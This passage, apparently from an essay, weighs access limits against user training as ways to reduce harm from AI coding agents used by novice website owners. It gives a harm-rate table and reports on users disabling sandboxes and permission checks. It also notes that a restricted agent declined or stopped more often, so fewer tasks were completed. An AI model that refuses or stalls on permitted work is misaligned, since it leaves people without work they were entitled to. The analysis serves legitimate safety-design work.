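| Option | Harm in familiar tasks | Harm in infrastructure tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.6% | 10% × 85% = 8.5% | 4.55% |
| Training | 0.6% | 10% × 42.5% = 4.25% | 2.4% |
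| Access limits | 0.6% | 2% × 85% = 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Both | 0.6% | 2% × 42.5% = 0.85% | 0.7% |

The failure rate is the agent's error rate multiplied by the owner's miss rate, so stopping half of the agent's errors would help as much as halving the owner's miss rate. Access limits help more in this example because they stop 80% of the errors. The comparison therefore depends on which of the two reductions is more realistic.

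Training would have to do a lot even to reach 2.4%, since the miss rate of 42.5% is about what the advanced programmers achieved on silent defects. To match the access limits, the miss rate would have to fall to 17%, far better than those programmers did. The 80% is also a guess, but a limit can stop some kinds of error completely. For example, an agent that can reach only a test database can't delete live accounts.

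The calculation assumes the errors that get past the limits are no harder to notice than the rest. Even if she missed all of them, the average would rise only to 1.3%. It also assumes that all harm is equally bad, that the limits don't stop her from finishing her work, and that she leaves them on.

### The case against restriction

The last two assumptions are the weakest. Restrictions make agents less useful. In a broader set of 682 tasks, Caper reduced the share that ended in harm from 19.7% to 6.7%, but the share completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%. The agent declined or stopped to ask more often. An expert can take over at that point, but the owner may be left with a broken site.

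Users who find restrictions frustrating look for ways around them. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users switch Codex to Full Access, which removes the sandbox, and that a sizable minority within OpenAI had allowed every command starting with "python". Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands. Users can also weaken a restriction by accident. In the forum thread *Run mode not respected*, Cursor conceded that a pre-ticked box could change a user's general settings when they approved a single command.

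Workarounds could reverse the comparison with training. If a quarter of novices switched the limits off completely, the average rate of harm would be

75% × 1.15% + 25% × 4.55% = 2.0%

which is still better than training. Above about 38%, training would be the better choice. A host that wants its limits to survive therefore has to let people finish ordinary work within them, for example by applying a tested migration for the owner so that she never needs to paste in a password.

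Novices who never have an accident may never learn what to fear. The owner could run her site safely for years because her host separates the databases, then move to a cheaper host that doesn't, without realizing she has lost that protection. This is a real drawback, but an accident on her live site would be a bad way to learn, because it would harm her members and she might not discover what had gone wrong.

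An owner can learn from a restriction if it comes with an explanation. Caper and Codex already give the agent a reason when they block an action, and a tool could show the owner the same reason in plain language. If the test database is a separate copy, she could also ask the agent to reset it and see what disappears without losing real data.
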